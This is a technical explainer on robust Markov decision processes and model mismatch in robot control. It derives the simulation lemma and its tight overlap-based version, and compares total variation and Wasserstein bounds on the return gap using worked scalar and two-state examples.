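# Robust Markov decision processes and performance bounds under model mismatch

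## Plants, simulators and the gap in return

Model mismatch is the difference between the model engineers use to design a controller and the physical system it controls. Some mismatch is unavoidable because no set of equations matches a real machine exactly. The standard way to describe the controller's task is as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices with uncertain consequences and numerical rewards. Performance bounds use the size of the model error to give an upper limit on the reward lost. In a robust Markov decision process, engineers replace the single model with a set of models and choose the controller with the highest worst-case reward across the set.

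The problem has become more important in robotics because learning by trial and error needs more trials than hardware can supply, so robots are trained in simulators. Sometimes the result transfers to the real robot almost unchanged. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports the startup Figure's claim that after it trained a walking policy this way, the real robot walked "with no tweaks or changes". According to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*, MolmoBot, from the research institute Ai2, picks up objects and opens drawers on real robots after training only in simulation. Lee adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that optimizing on a slightly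 faulty simulator favours behaviour that exploits the faults and can damage the robot.

### One number to keep at zero

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The nominal model is the simulator or set of equations used to design the controller. We can define the remaining terms with a very small example.

Suppose a machine regulates one quantity, and x is its deviation from the set point, or target value. The state describes the system at a given moment and is here just x. The action is the controller's correction, u. The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. In the simulator, the next deviation is x' = x + u, while on the plant it is x' = 1.2x + u. Both rules are deterministic, so all the probability is on one next state. Without correction, a deviation stays constant in the simulator but grows by a fifth at every step on the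 plant, so the simulator does not reproduce the plant's instability.

A policy, or controller, is a rule for choosing actions. The controller here is u = -0.5x. The reward at each step is 1 - |x| for deviations x of size up to 1, so it falls from 1 when x = 0 to 0 when |x| = 1.

The return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) per step:

return = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

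In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives these standard definitions for finitely many states and actions. He also proves the field's basic theorem, which is that for a given kernel, some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is best from every starting state.

With γ = 0.95, the largest possible return is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 - 0.95) = 20. The quantity 1/(1 - γ) is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Lobel and Parr (2024) recall in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that discounting is equivalent to a process that stops with probability 1 - γ at each step. At γ = 0.95, such a process lasts 20 steps on average, which is 0.4 seconds at 50 corrections a second.

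The planning horizon can differ from the horizon used to score the policy. *POMRL* (2022) studies planning with models estimated from data and finds that the best planning horizon is short when data are scarce and lengthens as the model improves. With a poor model, the harm from planning far ahead outweighs the benefit.

Starting from x = 1, the controller multiplies the deviation by 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 per step in the simulator and by 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7 on the plant. If the factor is a, the reward at step t is 1 - aᵗ, and the discounted sum is 1/(1 - γ) - 1/(1 - γa). That gives 20 - 1/(1 - 0.475) = 18.10 in the simulator and 20 - 1/(1 - 0.665) = 17.01 on the plant. The difference is only about 1.1 out of a possible 20 because feedback compensates for most of the 20 percent error in the dynamics.

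### Return gap and suboptimality loss

That 1.1 is a return gap, the difference between one policy's returns on two systems. It measures how far off the simulated score was, but not how much better the engineer could have done. The suboptimality loss measures that by comparing how two policies perform on the plant, the one she chose using the nominal model and the best policy for the plant.

All returns in the example start from x = 1. The best policy on the plant is u = -1.2x, which removes the deviation in one step and earns 0 + 0.95 × 20 = 19. The best policy in the simulator is u = -x.

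| Controller | Return in simulator | Return on plant | Return gap | Suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = -0.5x | 18.10 | 17.01 | 1.08 | 1.99 |
| u = -x | 19.00 | 18.77 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| u = -1.2x | 18.77 | 19.00 | -0.23 | 0 |

The return gap and the loss against the plant's best policy can each be zero when the other is not. Grand-Clément uses a three-state process in which a start state leads to a good state, worth 1, or a bad one, worth 0, and both lead back to the start. One action reaches the good state with probability p, the other with probability 1 - p. At γ = 0.95 the return from the start is 9.74 times the chance of reaching the good state. If the simulator has p = 0.9 and the plant has p = 0.6, the same action is best on both, so the loss is zero, but the return gap is 8.77 - 5.85 = 2.92. If the simulator instead has p = 0.5, every policy is optimal there, including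 one that picks between the actions with equal probability. That policy reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, so its return gap is zero, but if the plant has p = 0.9, its loss is 3.90.

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) write the objective of transfer as minimizing the gap in performance between simulator and machine. The coin toss would be a perfect solution to that objective as written. They surely mean a small gap at a high return, but the formula doesn't require a high return.

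Papers use the term "reality gap" differently. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) uses it for the difference in a solution's performance between simulation and device. Aljalbout and colleagues use it for the difference between the two environments, and call the return gap the "performance gap". The environments can differ greatly while the return gap is small, as the scalar controller shows.

Lobel and Parr split the loss of the policy that is best on the nominal model into three parts: the return gap of the plant's best policy, the difference between the two policies on the nominal model, and the return gap of the chosen policy. The middle part cannot be positive, because the chosen policy is the best one on that model. So if every policy's return gap is at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε. A bound on the return gap, such as the simulation lemma, is therefore useful even to someone who cares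 only about the loss. The argument needs the chosen policy to be optimal on the nominal model, and u = -0.5x is not. Of its loss of 1.99, the two return gaps contribute 0.23 and 1.08. The other 0.67 comes from the policy being too sluggish even in the simulator, not from model error.

Simulator errors that average to zero can still make the simulated return too high on average once the policy is optimized in the simulator. In the three-state process with p = 0.5 on the plant, suppose the simulator has p = 0.4 or p = 0.6 with equal probability. The designer picks whichever action looks better in the simulator, so in both cases the simulated return is 5.85, while the return on the plant is 4.87. Muratore and colleagues call the excess the simulation optimization bias and prove that on average it is never negative when the simulator's parameters come from the same distribution as the plant's.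 They distinguish it from the optimality gap, their term for the suboptimality loss averaged over that distribution.

### Where the mismatch comes from

In the simplest kind of mismatch, the equations have the right form but a parameter is wrong, such as the mass of an arm with a tool attached or the friction of a floor. Aljalbout and colleagues give overshoot and undershoot as the typical symptoms, and note that some parameters are hard to measure and drift over time. The scalar example is of this kind, with 1 in place of 1.2.

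Missing dynamics are worse than wrong parameter values, because no choice of parameters can correct for them. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese design a controller for a motor that turns a beam, treating the beam as rigid. The design looks excellent on the rigid model, but the real beam bends, and the controller is fast enough to excite the bending and make the loop unstable. They fix this with a controller slow enough to avoid exciting the bending, but the response is then much slower.

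Lag and delay are missing dynamics too. Most simulators treat a motor as delivering its torque at once, whereas a real one takes time to build it up. The error from omitting a delay depends on how fast the command oscillates, as Dahleh and colleagues show, so a single figure for model error can't describe it. For a delay of 10 milliseconds, the relative error in the plant's response is about 6 percent when the command oscillates once a second. At 50 oscillations a second it is 200 percent, because the plant then moves exactly opposite to the model.

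Memory is a subtler omission. A Markov decision process assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A battery-powered robot violates this assumption if its state includes only joint angles and speeds, because motor torque scales with battery voltage, which depends on the battery's history as well as its temperature and age.

Outside disturbances, such as a gust on a drone or debris under a wheel, act on the plant without being part of it. Simulators often leave them out or add independent random noise at each time step, but real gusts last longer than one step.

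Sensor error differs from all of these because the plant may behave exactly as modelled while the controller acts on a false reading. A drifting inertial sensor is the usual example. Suppose the sensor in the scalar example reads too high by a constant b. The controller then applies u = -0.5(x + b), and the plant settles at x = -1.67b rather than at zero. The simulator with the same faulty sensor settles at -b. The offset is larger in the plant because the plant has an instability that the simulator lacks.

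Some mismatch is deliberate. *Uncertain Systems* (Hinrichsen and Pritchard, 2005) lists simplification among model uncertainties. Engineers may have an accurate model and still linearize it or reduce its dimension so they can analyse it. Numerical rounding and time discretization add a little more mismatch.

### Two distances between kernels

Bounding the effect of a mismatch requires a measure of its size. A kernel assigns a probability distribution to each state and action, so comparing two kernels means measuring how far apart two distributions are.

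Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. If a walking robot's foot holds, slips 1 cm or slips 5 cm with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the simulator and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the plant, the absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.2. The two distributions share the other 0.8 of the probability, and Lobel and Parr picture the distance in terms of this overlap. Their error symbol stands for the full sum, 0.4, so comparing bounds across papers requires checking for this factor of two.

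Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Here a tenth of the probability must move from 0 to 1 cm and another tenth from 0 to 5 cm, so the distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.6 cm. If the long slip were 50 cm instead of 5, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 5.1 cm, but the total variation distance would stay at 0.2 because it depends only on whether outcomes coincide. Since Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are, it depends on the engineer's choice of units and on how she weighs, say, centimetres against degrees.

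The choice of distance matters for physical machines. In the scalar example, the next deviations differ by 0.2|x|, which is the Wasserstein distance. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, for every nonzero x, because two different points share no probability, and it would still be 1 if the plant's factor were 1.0001.

The distances for all states and actions must still be combined into one error. Lobel and Parr take the worst state, as most bounds do. Aljalbout and colleagues average over the states and actions that occur on the real machine. In the example, the worst Wasserstein error over deviations up to 1 is 0.2. The average error along the plant's run from x = 1, with step t weighted by γᵗ, is 0.03, because the controller soon brings x close to zero, where the two kernels agree.

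Anyone can compute these numbers because the factor 1.2 is given. On a real machine it is not given, and the obvious tests can mislead. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a test that replays the machine's recorded actions in the simulator without feedback and compares the two paths. In this example, the simulated deviation drifts to -0.67 while the real one goes to zero, although the same controller brings both to zero when its feedback is intact. arg min's *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture blog on control, answers "No one knows" to the question of how accurate a simulator needs to be, and cites a driving study where a crude model of the car did as well as a more accurate one. The question involves two separate problems: how large the loss can be for a given model error, and how to find that error with only the machine and the simulator.

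## How one-step errors add up over the horizon: the simulation lemma

A simulator that is slightly wrong about each step can be very wrong about a hundred steps, and the simulation lemma puts a limit on how wrong. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the same policy runs on the plant and in the simulator. Then from every starting state,

return gap ≤ e_R/(1 - γ) + γe_T/(2(1 - γ)²)

Here e_R is the simulator's largest error in expected reward over all states and actions, and e_T is the largest L1 distance between the simulator's and the plant's next-state distributions. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so p = e_T/2 is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in one step.

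Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the first version of the lemma for an algorithm that builds a model while it explores and must determine when the model is good enough to plan with. They limited the error in each transition probability, and the limit shrinks as the number of states grows. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and a tolerated gap of 10 out of 100, the limit is roughly 10⁻¹³, up to a constant. They only needed a polynomial bound, so they had no reason to make it tight. The L1 form, which Lobel and Parr trace to follow-up work in 2003, allows e_T = 0.002 for the same gap, and an error of two in a million in each probability is small enough to meet that condition.

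Some papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), write the lemma's transition term with only one explicit factor of 1/(1 - γ). The bound is the same, because V_max, the largest possible return, contains the other factor.

### Where the squared horizon comes from

Write V(s) for the policy's return from state s on the plant and V̂(s) for its return in the simulator. The Bellman equation splits a return into the immediate reward and the discounted average return from the next state. Subtracting the simulator's equation from the plant's gives three differences:

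1. the difference in immediate reward, at most e_R;
2. γ times the difference between the average of V over the plant's next states and the average of V over the simulator's;
3. γ times the average of V - V̂ over the simulator's next states, at most γD, where D is the largest return gap from any state.

In the middle difference the function is the same and only the distributions differ. V lies between 0 and 1/(1 - γ), so moving a share p of the probability can change its average by at most p/(1 - γ). Together,

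D ≤ e_R + γp/(1 - γ) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma.

The transition term has two factors of 1/(1 - γ). One is the return that can be lost when a step leads to the wrong next state, since that can affect every later reward. The other is the number of steps at which this can happen. The reward term has only one factor because an error in one reward doesn't affect later rewards. At γ = 0.99, where the largest return is 100, a reward error of 0.01 can open a gap of at most 1, while the lemma allows a gap of 99 for a transition error of p = 0.01.

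For a task of H steps without discounting, the same argument gives the bound e_R·H + e_T·H(H - 1)/4. An error at the first step can affect H - 1 later rewards, an error at the second can affect H - 2, and so on, so the total grows with H². With H = 100 and p = 0.01, the bound is 49.5.

### Probability can only leave the modelled course once

The recursion counts an error of p at every step, as if all the probability were still where the simulator predicts. But probability that first deviates from the prediction at step 3 can't first deviate again at step 40. Lobel and Parr show that the same style of recursion, applied to the state distributions themselves, gives a bound on their L1 distance that grows by e_T at every step without limit, even though that distance can never exceed 2.

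They track the overlap instead, which is the probability that the two systems' state distributions have in common. The overlap starts at 1. At each step both systems move the shared part by kernels that agree on at least 1 - p of the probability, so at least that fraction of the overlap survives, and after t steps at least (1 - p)ᵗ is left. Rewards on the overlap differ by at most e_R and rewards on the rest by at most 1. Adding this up over all steps with discounting gives

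return gap ≤ 1/(1 - γ) - (1 - e_R)/(1 - γ(1 - p))

The new bound is tight, including its constants, because a two-state example attains it. In the simulator, a working state gives a reward of 1 at every step and lasts forever. On the plant, each step has a 1 percent chance of moving the system to a permanent failed state with reward 0. So e_T = 0.02 and e_R = 0. At γ = 0.99 the return is 100 in the simulator and 1/(1 - 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25 on the plant. The gap of 49.75 equals the new bound, while the old bound is 99.

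Suppose a walking robot has a 1 percent chance per control step of meeting something the simulator lacks, such as a loose tile, and never recovers from it. Discounting at 0.99 already acts like a 1 percent chance per step that the task ends. The tile adds another 1 percent chance, so the expected number of useful steps drops from 100 to about 50.

| Probability of leaving the modelled course, per step (p) | Old bound | Tight bound | Largest possible return |
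|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.75 | 100 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 | 100 |

With e_R = 0, the tight bound as a fraction of the largest return is γp/(1 - γ + γp). It depends mainly on how p compares with 1 - γ, and about half the return is at risk when they are equal. For much smaller p, the two bounds nearly coincide. Lobel and Parr show that the old lemma is the first-order expansion of theirs around zero error, so the loss does grow with the squared horizon when errors are small, but not once the predicted loss gets close to the largest possible loss.

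The finite-horizon bound improves too, from 49.5 to 36.6 in the 100-step example. Other papers cap the overcounting. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), for instance, bounds the drift after H steps by the smaller of 1 and H times the one-step error. This keeps the bound from exceeding 1, but with p = 0.01 and H = 100 it has already reached 1, while the overlap argument gives a bound of 0.63.

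Even the tight bound is a worst case, in which the plant never recovers after deviating from the model. Feedback controllers are designed largely to correct deviations, so the real gap can be far smaller than the bound for the same p.

### What a faster control rate does

The horizon in the lemma is measured in steps, and an engineer chooses how long each step lasts. At 50 corrections a second, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 2 seconds. Keeping the 2-second horizon at 500 corrections a second requires γ = 0.999, which makes the horizon 1,000 steps. Whether the bound gets worse depends on how p changes with the step length.

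If the mismatch comes from events that occur at a fixed rate in time, such as encounters with loose tiles, making each step ten times shorter cuts p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the bound stays at half the largest return. But p doesn't drop if the mismatch is tied to steps. For example, if the simulator leaves out a radio link's loss of 1 percent of commands, p is still 1 percent at the higher rate, and the tight bound rises to 91 percent of the largest return. That is surely too pessimistic, because one lost command in 500 matters less than one in 50, and total variation distance doesn't account for how much an error matters.

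Errors partly hidden by noise fall between these. Suppose random noise disturbs the plant and the simulator has a small constant error in the average motion. Over a step ten times shorter, the error in the average shrinks tenfold, but the random spread shrinks only by √10. The error relative to the spread therefore falls by a factor of √10, and p falls from 1 percent to about 0.32 percent. The shorter step raises the bound to 76 percent of the largest return, even though the simulator is no less accurate than before, so anyone comparing bounds for two controllers should check that they run at the same rate. For deterministic physics, p is 1 at any rate, as the scalar example showed, and a different distance is needed.

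### From the return gap to the loss

The loss of the simulator's best policy is at most twice the largest return gap, so the lemma's bound on the gap has to be doubled to bound the loss. For p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the old lemma bounds the loss by 198, which is more than the largest possible return, while the tight bound is 99.5.

The factor of two is nearly tight. Suppose a machine can work, which pays slightly less than 0.99 per step, or search, which pays nothing. In the simulator, working has a 1 percent chance per step of breaking the machine for good, and searching has a 1 percent chance per step of finding a mode that pays 1 per step forever. On the plant neither event ever happens, so both simulator errors have p = 0.01. At γ = 0.99 both policies earn about 49.75 in the simulator, but searching earns slightly more, so the simulator's best policy is to search forever. On the plant that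 policy earns 0, while working would have earned almost 99. If the machine was already working, switching to the new policy loses all of that return. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) proves a loss bound with this factor of two and points out that the bound doesn't guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the existing one.

At the other extreme, a model can misestimate the return and still produce the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a small experiment on when to replace an engine, using transition probabilities estimated from samples. The average error in the optimal return was 0.50 with 25 samples per state and action, and 0.036 with 5,000. Across 200 random seeds, the estimated model always produced the right policy, which was to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one. *Predict the Reward,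 Not the World* gives the condition for this: if the best choice's return exceeds the second-best's by more than twice the largest error in the estimated returns, the model must pick the best choice. In the machine example, working had a return 99 higher than searching, and the bound of 99.5 was just too large to rule out the wrong choice.

Restricting the candidate policies also helps. A problem set from Stanford's reinforcement learning course derives the doubled bound for a limited class of policies. Only the return gaps of policies in that class matter, but the loss grows by the difference in return between the best policy in the class and the best one overall. A small class can exclude "search forever", but it may also exclude the best controller.

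### Errors along the policy's own path

Everything so far uses the worst error at any state and action. An exact formula replaces it with the errors the policy meets. When the simulator's rewards are right,

simulated return - plant return = γ × the sum, over states and actions, of (discounted visits on the plant) × (average V̂ over the simulator's next states - average V̂ over the plant's next states)

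Jamieson, in lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, proves the mirror image, with visits counted in the simulator and returns measured on the plant.

For the scalar controller u = -0.5x, the simulated return is V̂(x) = 20 - 1.905|x|. From a deviation x, the simulator moves to 0.5x and the plant to 0.7x, so V̂ differs by 0.381|x| between the two next states. On the plant, the discounted sum of deviations starting from x = 1 is 2.985. The formula therefore gives a return gap of 0.95 × 0.381 × 2.985 = 1.08, which matches the earlier table. The tight worst-case bound for the same pair of systems is 19.

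The formula requires knowing which states the policy visits on the plant, but an engineer's data normally come from another policy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present a version for this case, "Simulation Lemma II". It averages the model error over the data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected them. Both terms still grow with the square of the horizon. At γ = 0.99 with rewards up to 1, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible return unless the two policies' action choices are within about 0.00001 of each other in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that is zero when they agree. Luo and colleagues cite this compounding of errors as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

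The exact formula also explains why optimizing on a simulator tends to overestimate the plant return. The simulated return equals the plant return plus an error term for each state visit, which is positive where the simulator's next states are too good and negative where they are too bad. The optimizer maximizes the sum, so it gains as much from a positive error as from real reward. It avoids states where the simulator is too pessimistic, and so misses what they really offer. The search policy's simulated return came entirely from positive errors. This happens even when nobody looks for the simulator's faults, and it is the mechanism behind the simulation optimization bias that Muratore and colleagues describe.

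This is also why a small average error doesn't guarantee that the simulator's best policy performs well on the plant. The policy's loss has two parts. One is the return gap of the plant's best policy, whose visits don't depend on the simulator, so errors in states it doesn't visit don't affect it. The other is the return gap of the chosen policy, and the errors affect which policy is chosen. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives two corresponding bounds. The bound for the simulator's best policy uses the largest error over all policies, and the bound for a more careful planning method uses only an error weighted along the optimal policy.

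### Training the simulator against the policies that would exploit it

Policy optimization can exploit a simulator's errors, so one response is to look for those errors beforehand. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) choose the simulator that minimizes the largest gap between simulated and real returns over all policies. The usual method instead minimizes the average error in predicting the next state. Their example is a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static predicts the scene badly but still gives the correct return for every policy.

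Searching over all policies takes too much computation, so they bound the largest return gap by the one-step errors on the data, multiplied by a coverage constant κ. This constant measures how much more often a policy of interest may visit a state and action than the data do. If the data miss a state and action that some policy of interest can reach, κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Their bound for total variation still grows with the squared horizon, because it contains one explicit factor of 1/(1 - γ) and κ adds another. They don't normalize a policy's visit counts, so the visits sum to 1/(1 - γ) and κ is at least that large, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. With perfect coverage, their bound equals the old lemma with the average error in place of the worst one, which is still an improvement.

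To improve coverage, they define an Error-MDP, which has the plant's transitions but whose reward at each step is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the plant's. A policy trained on this reward seeks out states where the simulator is least accurate, and the data it gathers are used in the next round of training. They prove that the largest return gap is at most the product of γ, the best return in the Error-MDP, and a constant for how steeply the simulated return changes with the state. They call this a duality, but it is only an upper bound, because a policy can collect large errors that have no effect on reward, such as errors in predicting television static.

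The experiments measured prediction accuracy on five simulated systems, from a pendulum to a running cheetah, with training data that underrepresented difficult regions such as ground contact and joint limits. Compared with ordinary fitting, the method reduced prediction error in those regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error also fell for four systems but rose for the pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076, as the model became less accurate in easy regions.

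The more informative test trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. On four control tasks, each with a million steps of data, these policies came close to the best possible return. Policies trained in simulators fitted in the ordinary way to data from a reward-seeking policy failed on three of the four. The two methods differ in how they collect data and how they fit the model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeking out errors. The test also used a physics simulator, MuJoCo, as the real environment. On a physical robot, a policy rewarded for reaching the places where the model is worst would cause falls and hard stops, and someone would have to limit it.

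### Bounds without the horizon

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, obtain guarantees that depend on the horizon only logarithmically or not at all. Their learner keeps every model in a given class that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. If it has only a fixed dataset, it then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over these models.

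The simulation lemma's bound grows with the horizon because it multiplies the range of possible returns by the kernel error at each of H steps. Wang and colleagues replace the range with the spread of the return from the next state, since a small kernel error can't change the average return much if the return hardly varies on the plant. They assume that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, which limits the variance of the return. The one-step variances along a run add up to roughly that variance, however long the run is. The fitting error, summed over all steps of all recorded runs, also stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the runs, since every step is another observation of the same kernel.

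If K recorded runs cover a good policy well, the learned policy's shortfall relative to that policy shrinks like 1/√K, or like 1/K if the plant is deterministic.

This is consistent with the two-state example, where a fixed 1 percent error per step halves the return. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, the per-step error falls as data accumulate. That requires a kernel that stays the same over time and, above all, a class of candidate models that contains the plant. If an engineer fits rigid-beam models to a beam that bends, some error will remain at every step however many runs she records, and the resulting loss can still grow with the horizon.

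## Bounds for continuous physical dynamics: Wasserstein distance and Lipschitz constants

A simulator can predict a robot arm's next position to within a millimetre and still have the largest possible error in total variation distance. As in the scalar example, this happens whenever the simulator and the plant are deterministic and their next states differ at all. The tight form of the simulation lemma then bounds the return gap by γ/(1 - γ), the largest possible discounted return after the first reward, regardless of the size of the position error.

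Even when both the plant and the model are random, total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence may not measure how close they are. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a plant that adds or subtracts a constant c₁ at random and a model that adds or subtracts c₂. Unless the constants are equal, the total variation distance is 1 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ - c₂|, so it shrinks as the model improves.

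They also generated 100,000 random ten-state processes, each with a random model, and compared each model's error with the error in its predicted returns. When the reward rose with the state's number, so that neighbouring states had similar returns, the Wasserstein error predicted the return error best. When the rewards were random, it had no advantage. Wasserstein distance is useful only if nearby states have similar returns, and the bounds express this condition with Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the reward 1 - |x|, it is 1.

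### How far a prediction drifts

Let D be the largest Wasserstein distance between the simulator's and the plant's next-state distributions over all states and actions. D can also serve as the radius of an uncertainty set. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, so that two copies of a system that start a distance d apart and receive the same action are at most Kd apart one step later. For random systems, Asadi and colleagues treat each step as a draw from a set of deterministic functions, with probabilities that don't depend on the state, and use the largest Lipschitz constant in the set. In their grid maze this constant is 2, because when two neighbours move the same way, one may hit a wall while the other moves on.

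Suppose the simulated state is already off by E. On the next step the simulator starts from the wrong state, which stretches the error to at most KE, and its own one-step error adds at most D. Repeating this from a shared starting state gives

error after n steps ≤ D(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

The argument works with either the simulator's or the plant's Lipschitz constant, so the bound can use the smaller one. Both systems must receive the same fixed sequence of actions. The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 1 mm.

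| K | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.2 m | 138 m |

When K is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds D/(1 - K). When K is 1, the errors add up without fading. When K is above 1, they grow exponentially, as they do for a pole balanced on end. If the pole is a metre long with its mass at the top, a small error in its tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every third of a second, so K is about 1.065 at 50 steps a second.

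### From drift to return

If the reward has Lipschitz constant K_R, a drift of E changes it by at most K_R × E. Discounting these changes and adding them over all steps gives the value bound of Asadi and colleagues:

return gap ≤ γK_R D/((1 - γ)(1 - γK))

The reward must depend only on the state and be the same in both systems. The policy is fixed and counts as part of the dynamics. The sum is finite only if γK < 1, so the discount must shrink errors faster than the dynamics amplify them. For the falling pole, this requires an effective horizon shorter than a third of a second.

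The bound is linear in the horizon when K is well below 1 and quadratic, as in the simulation lemma, when K = 1.

In the scalar example, D is 0.2 for deviations up to 1 and K_R is 1. Under the controller u = -0.5x, the simulator multiplies deviations by 0.5, so K is 0.5, and the plant multiplies them by 0.7. The bound is 0.95 × 0.2/(0.05 × 0.525) = 7.24. This is much tighter than the total variation bound of 19, but still almost seven times the true gap of 1.08.

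All of the remaining slack comes from D. The bound assumes an error of 0.2 at every step, but the plant's error is that large only at the start, at x = 1. The discounted sum of a constant 0.2 is 4, while that of the plant's errors is 0.60. Replacing 4 with 0.60 lowers the bound from 7.24 to exactly 1.08. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove a bound of this sharper kind in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound multiplies the Wasserstein errors along the plant's path by the Lipschitz constant of the simulated return.

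Asadi and colleagues prove that their bound is exact for linear dynamics with a constant offset, so no better bound is possible from D and K alone. For example, suppose the simulator's closed loop is x' = 0.5x and the plant's is x' = 0.5x + 0.2. Starting from zero, the simulator stays at zero while the plant approaches 0.4, and the return gap is 7.24. D and K are the same as before, and the only difference is that this error doesn't vanish at the set point.

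It therefore helps to know how the error varies with the state. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single D with a function of state and input, though its "real" system is itself a stochastic simulator. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) instead limits how fast the model error can change from one state to the next. Two runs of the real system then converge completely to each other, whereas bounding the error separately on each run leaves a constant offset between them. The point where they meet can still miss the target by an amount that grows with the model error.

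The Wasserstein bound also holds up better than the total variation bound when the control rate changes. If the motion is smooth and the time steps become ten times shorter, D, 1 - γ and 1 - γK all shrink about tenfold. The bound and the largest possible return then both grow about tenfold, so their ratio stays about the same.

We bound the suboptimality loss by adding the bounds for two policies, the simulator's best and the plant's best. In the example, these policies are u = -x and u = -1.2x. Each brings the deviation to zero in one step on one of the two systems, so K is 0 and each bound is 3.8. The loss is at most 7.6, while the actual loss is 0.23. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) bounds the loss directly from the largest Wasserstein distance between the kernels.

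### Feedback changes K

K in the value bound is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, the system with its controller running. Without the controller, the constant is 1 for the simulator and 1.2 for the plant. Setting K = 1 gives a bound of 76, nearly four times the largest possible return. Feedback lowers the bound to 7.24 for the same simulator. Replaying recorded actions removes the feedback, so K returns to 1 and the errors add up.

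Combining the Lipschitz constants of the simulator and the controller gives only an upper bound on the closed-loop constant. The simulator's constant is 1 in both state and action, and the controller's is 0.5, so the bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The true value is 0.5 because the controller counteracts deviations. The bound doesn't reflect this, since Lipschitz constants have no sign. A controller of the same strength but the opposite sign would give 1.5.

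A less reactive controller isn't necessarily safer either. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) limits how sharply a humanoid's policy reacts to its observations. The comparison policy had the same limit in all directions, with a Lipschitz constant of 2.0, and lower values made the control unstable.

Since the smaller constant is enough, an engineer can check contraction in the simulator alone, without running the robot, but D must still hold at every state the plant visits. If the plant's factor were 1.6 instead of 1.2, the closed-loop factor would be 0.5 in the simulator and 1.1 on the plant. D would be 0.6 for deviations up to 1, but a plant starting at x = 1 would leave that range on the first step.

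K also depends on the units of the state variables. Suppose that at each step of a control loop, the velocity error halves, and the new position error is half the old one plus twice the old velocity error. Starting from zero position error, a velocity error of 1 produces a position error of 2 in one step, so K is above 2. After ten steps, the position error is only about 0.04. If each unit of velocity error counts as 8 units of distance, K falls below 0.75. D and K_R must then use the same units. A large part of contraction analysis in control theory is finding a distance measure under which the loop contracts.

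The general form of this property is incremental stability. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines it by comparing two runs of the same loop, one with disturbed inputs. The distance between the runs must stay below the sum of a term that depends on their initial distance and fades with time, and a term that depends only on the largest disturbance. Model error counts as another disturbance in such a bound.

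This is stronger than ordinary stability, which requires only that runs end at the target. Their counterexample is a system in the plane that shrinks the state towards the origin at each step, but rotates it one way on the right half of the plane and the other way on the left. If it shrinks the state by 5 percent and rotates it by 0.2 radians per step, two runs that start a distance of 1 below the origin, just to either side of the dividing line, move in opposite directions and are 1.4 apart after seven steps. Both still end at the origin, but a return that depends on the path can differ greatly between them, however small the initial error.

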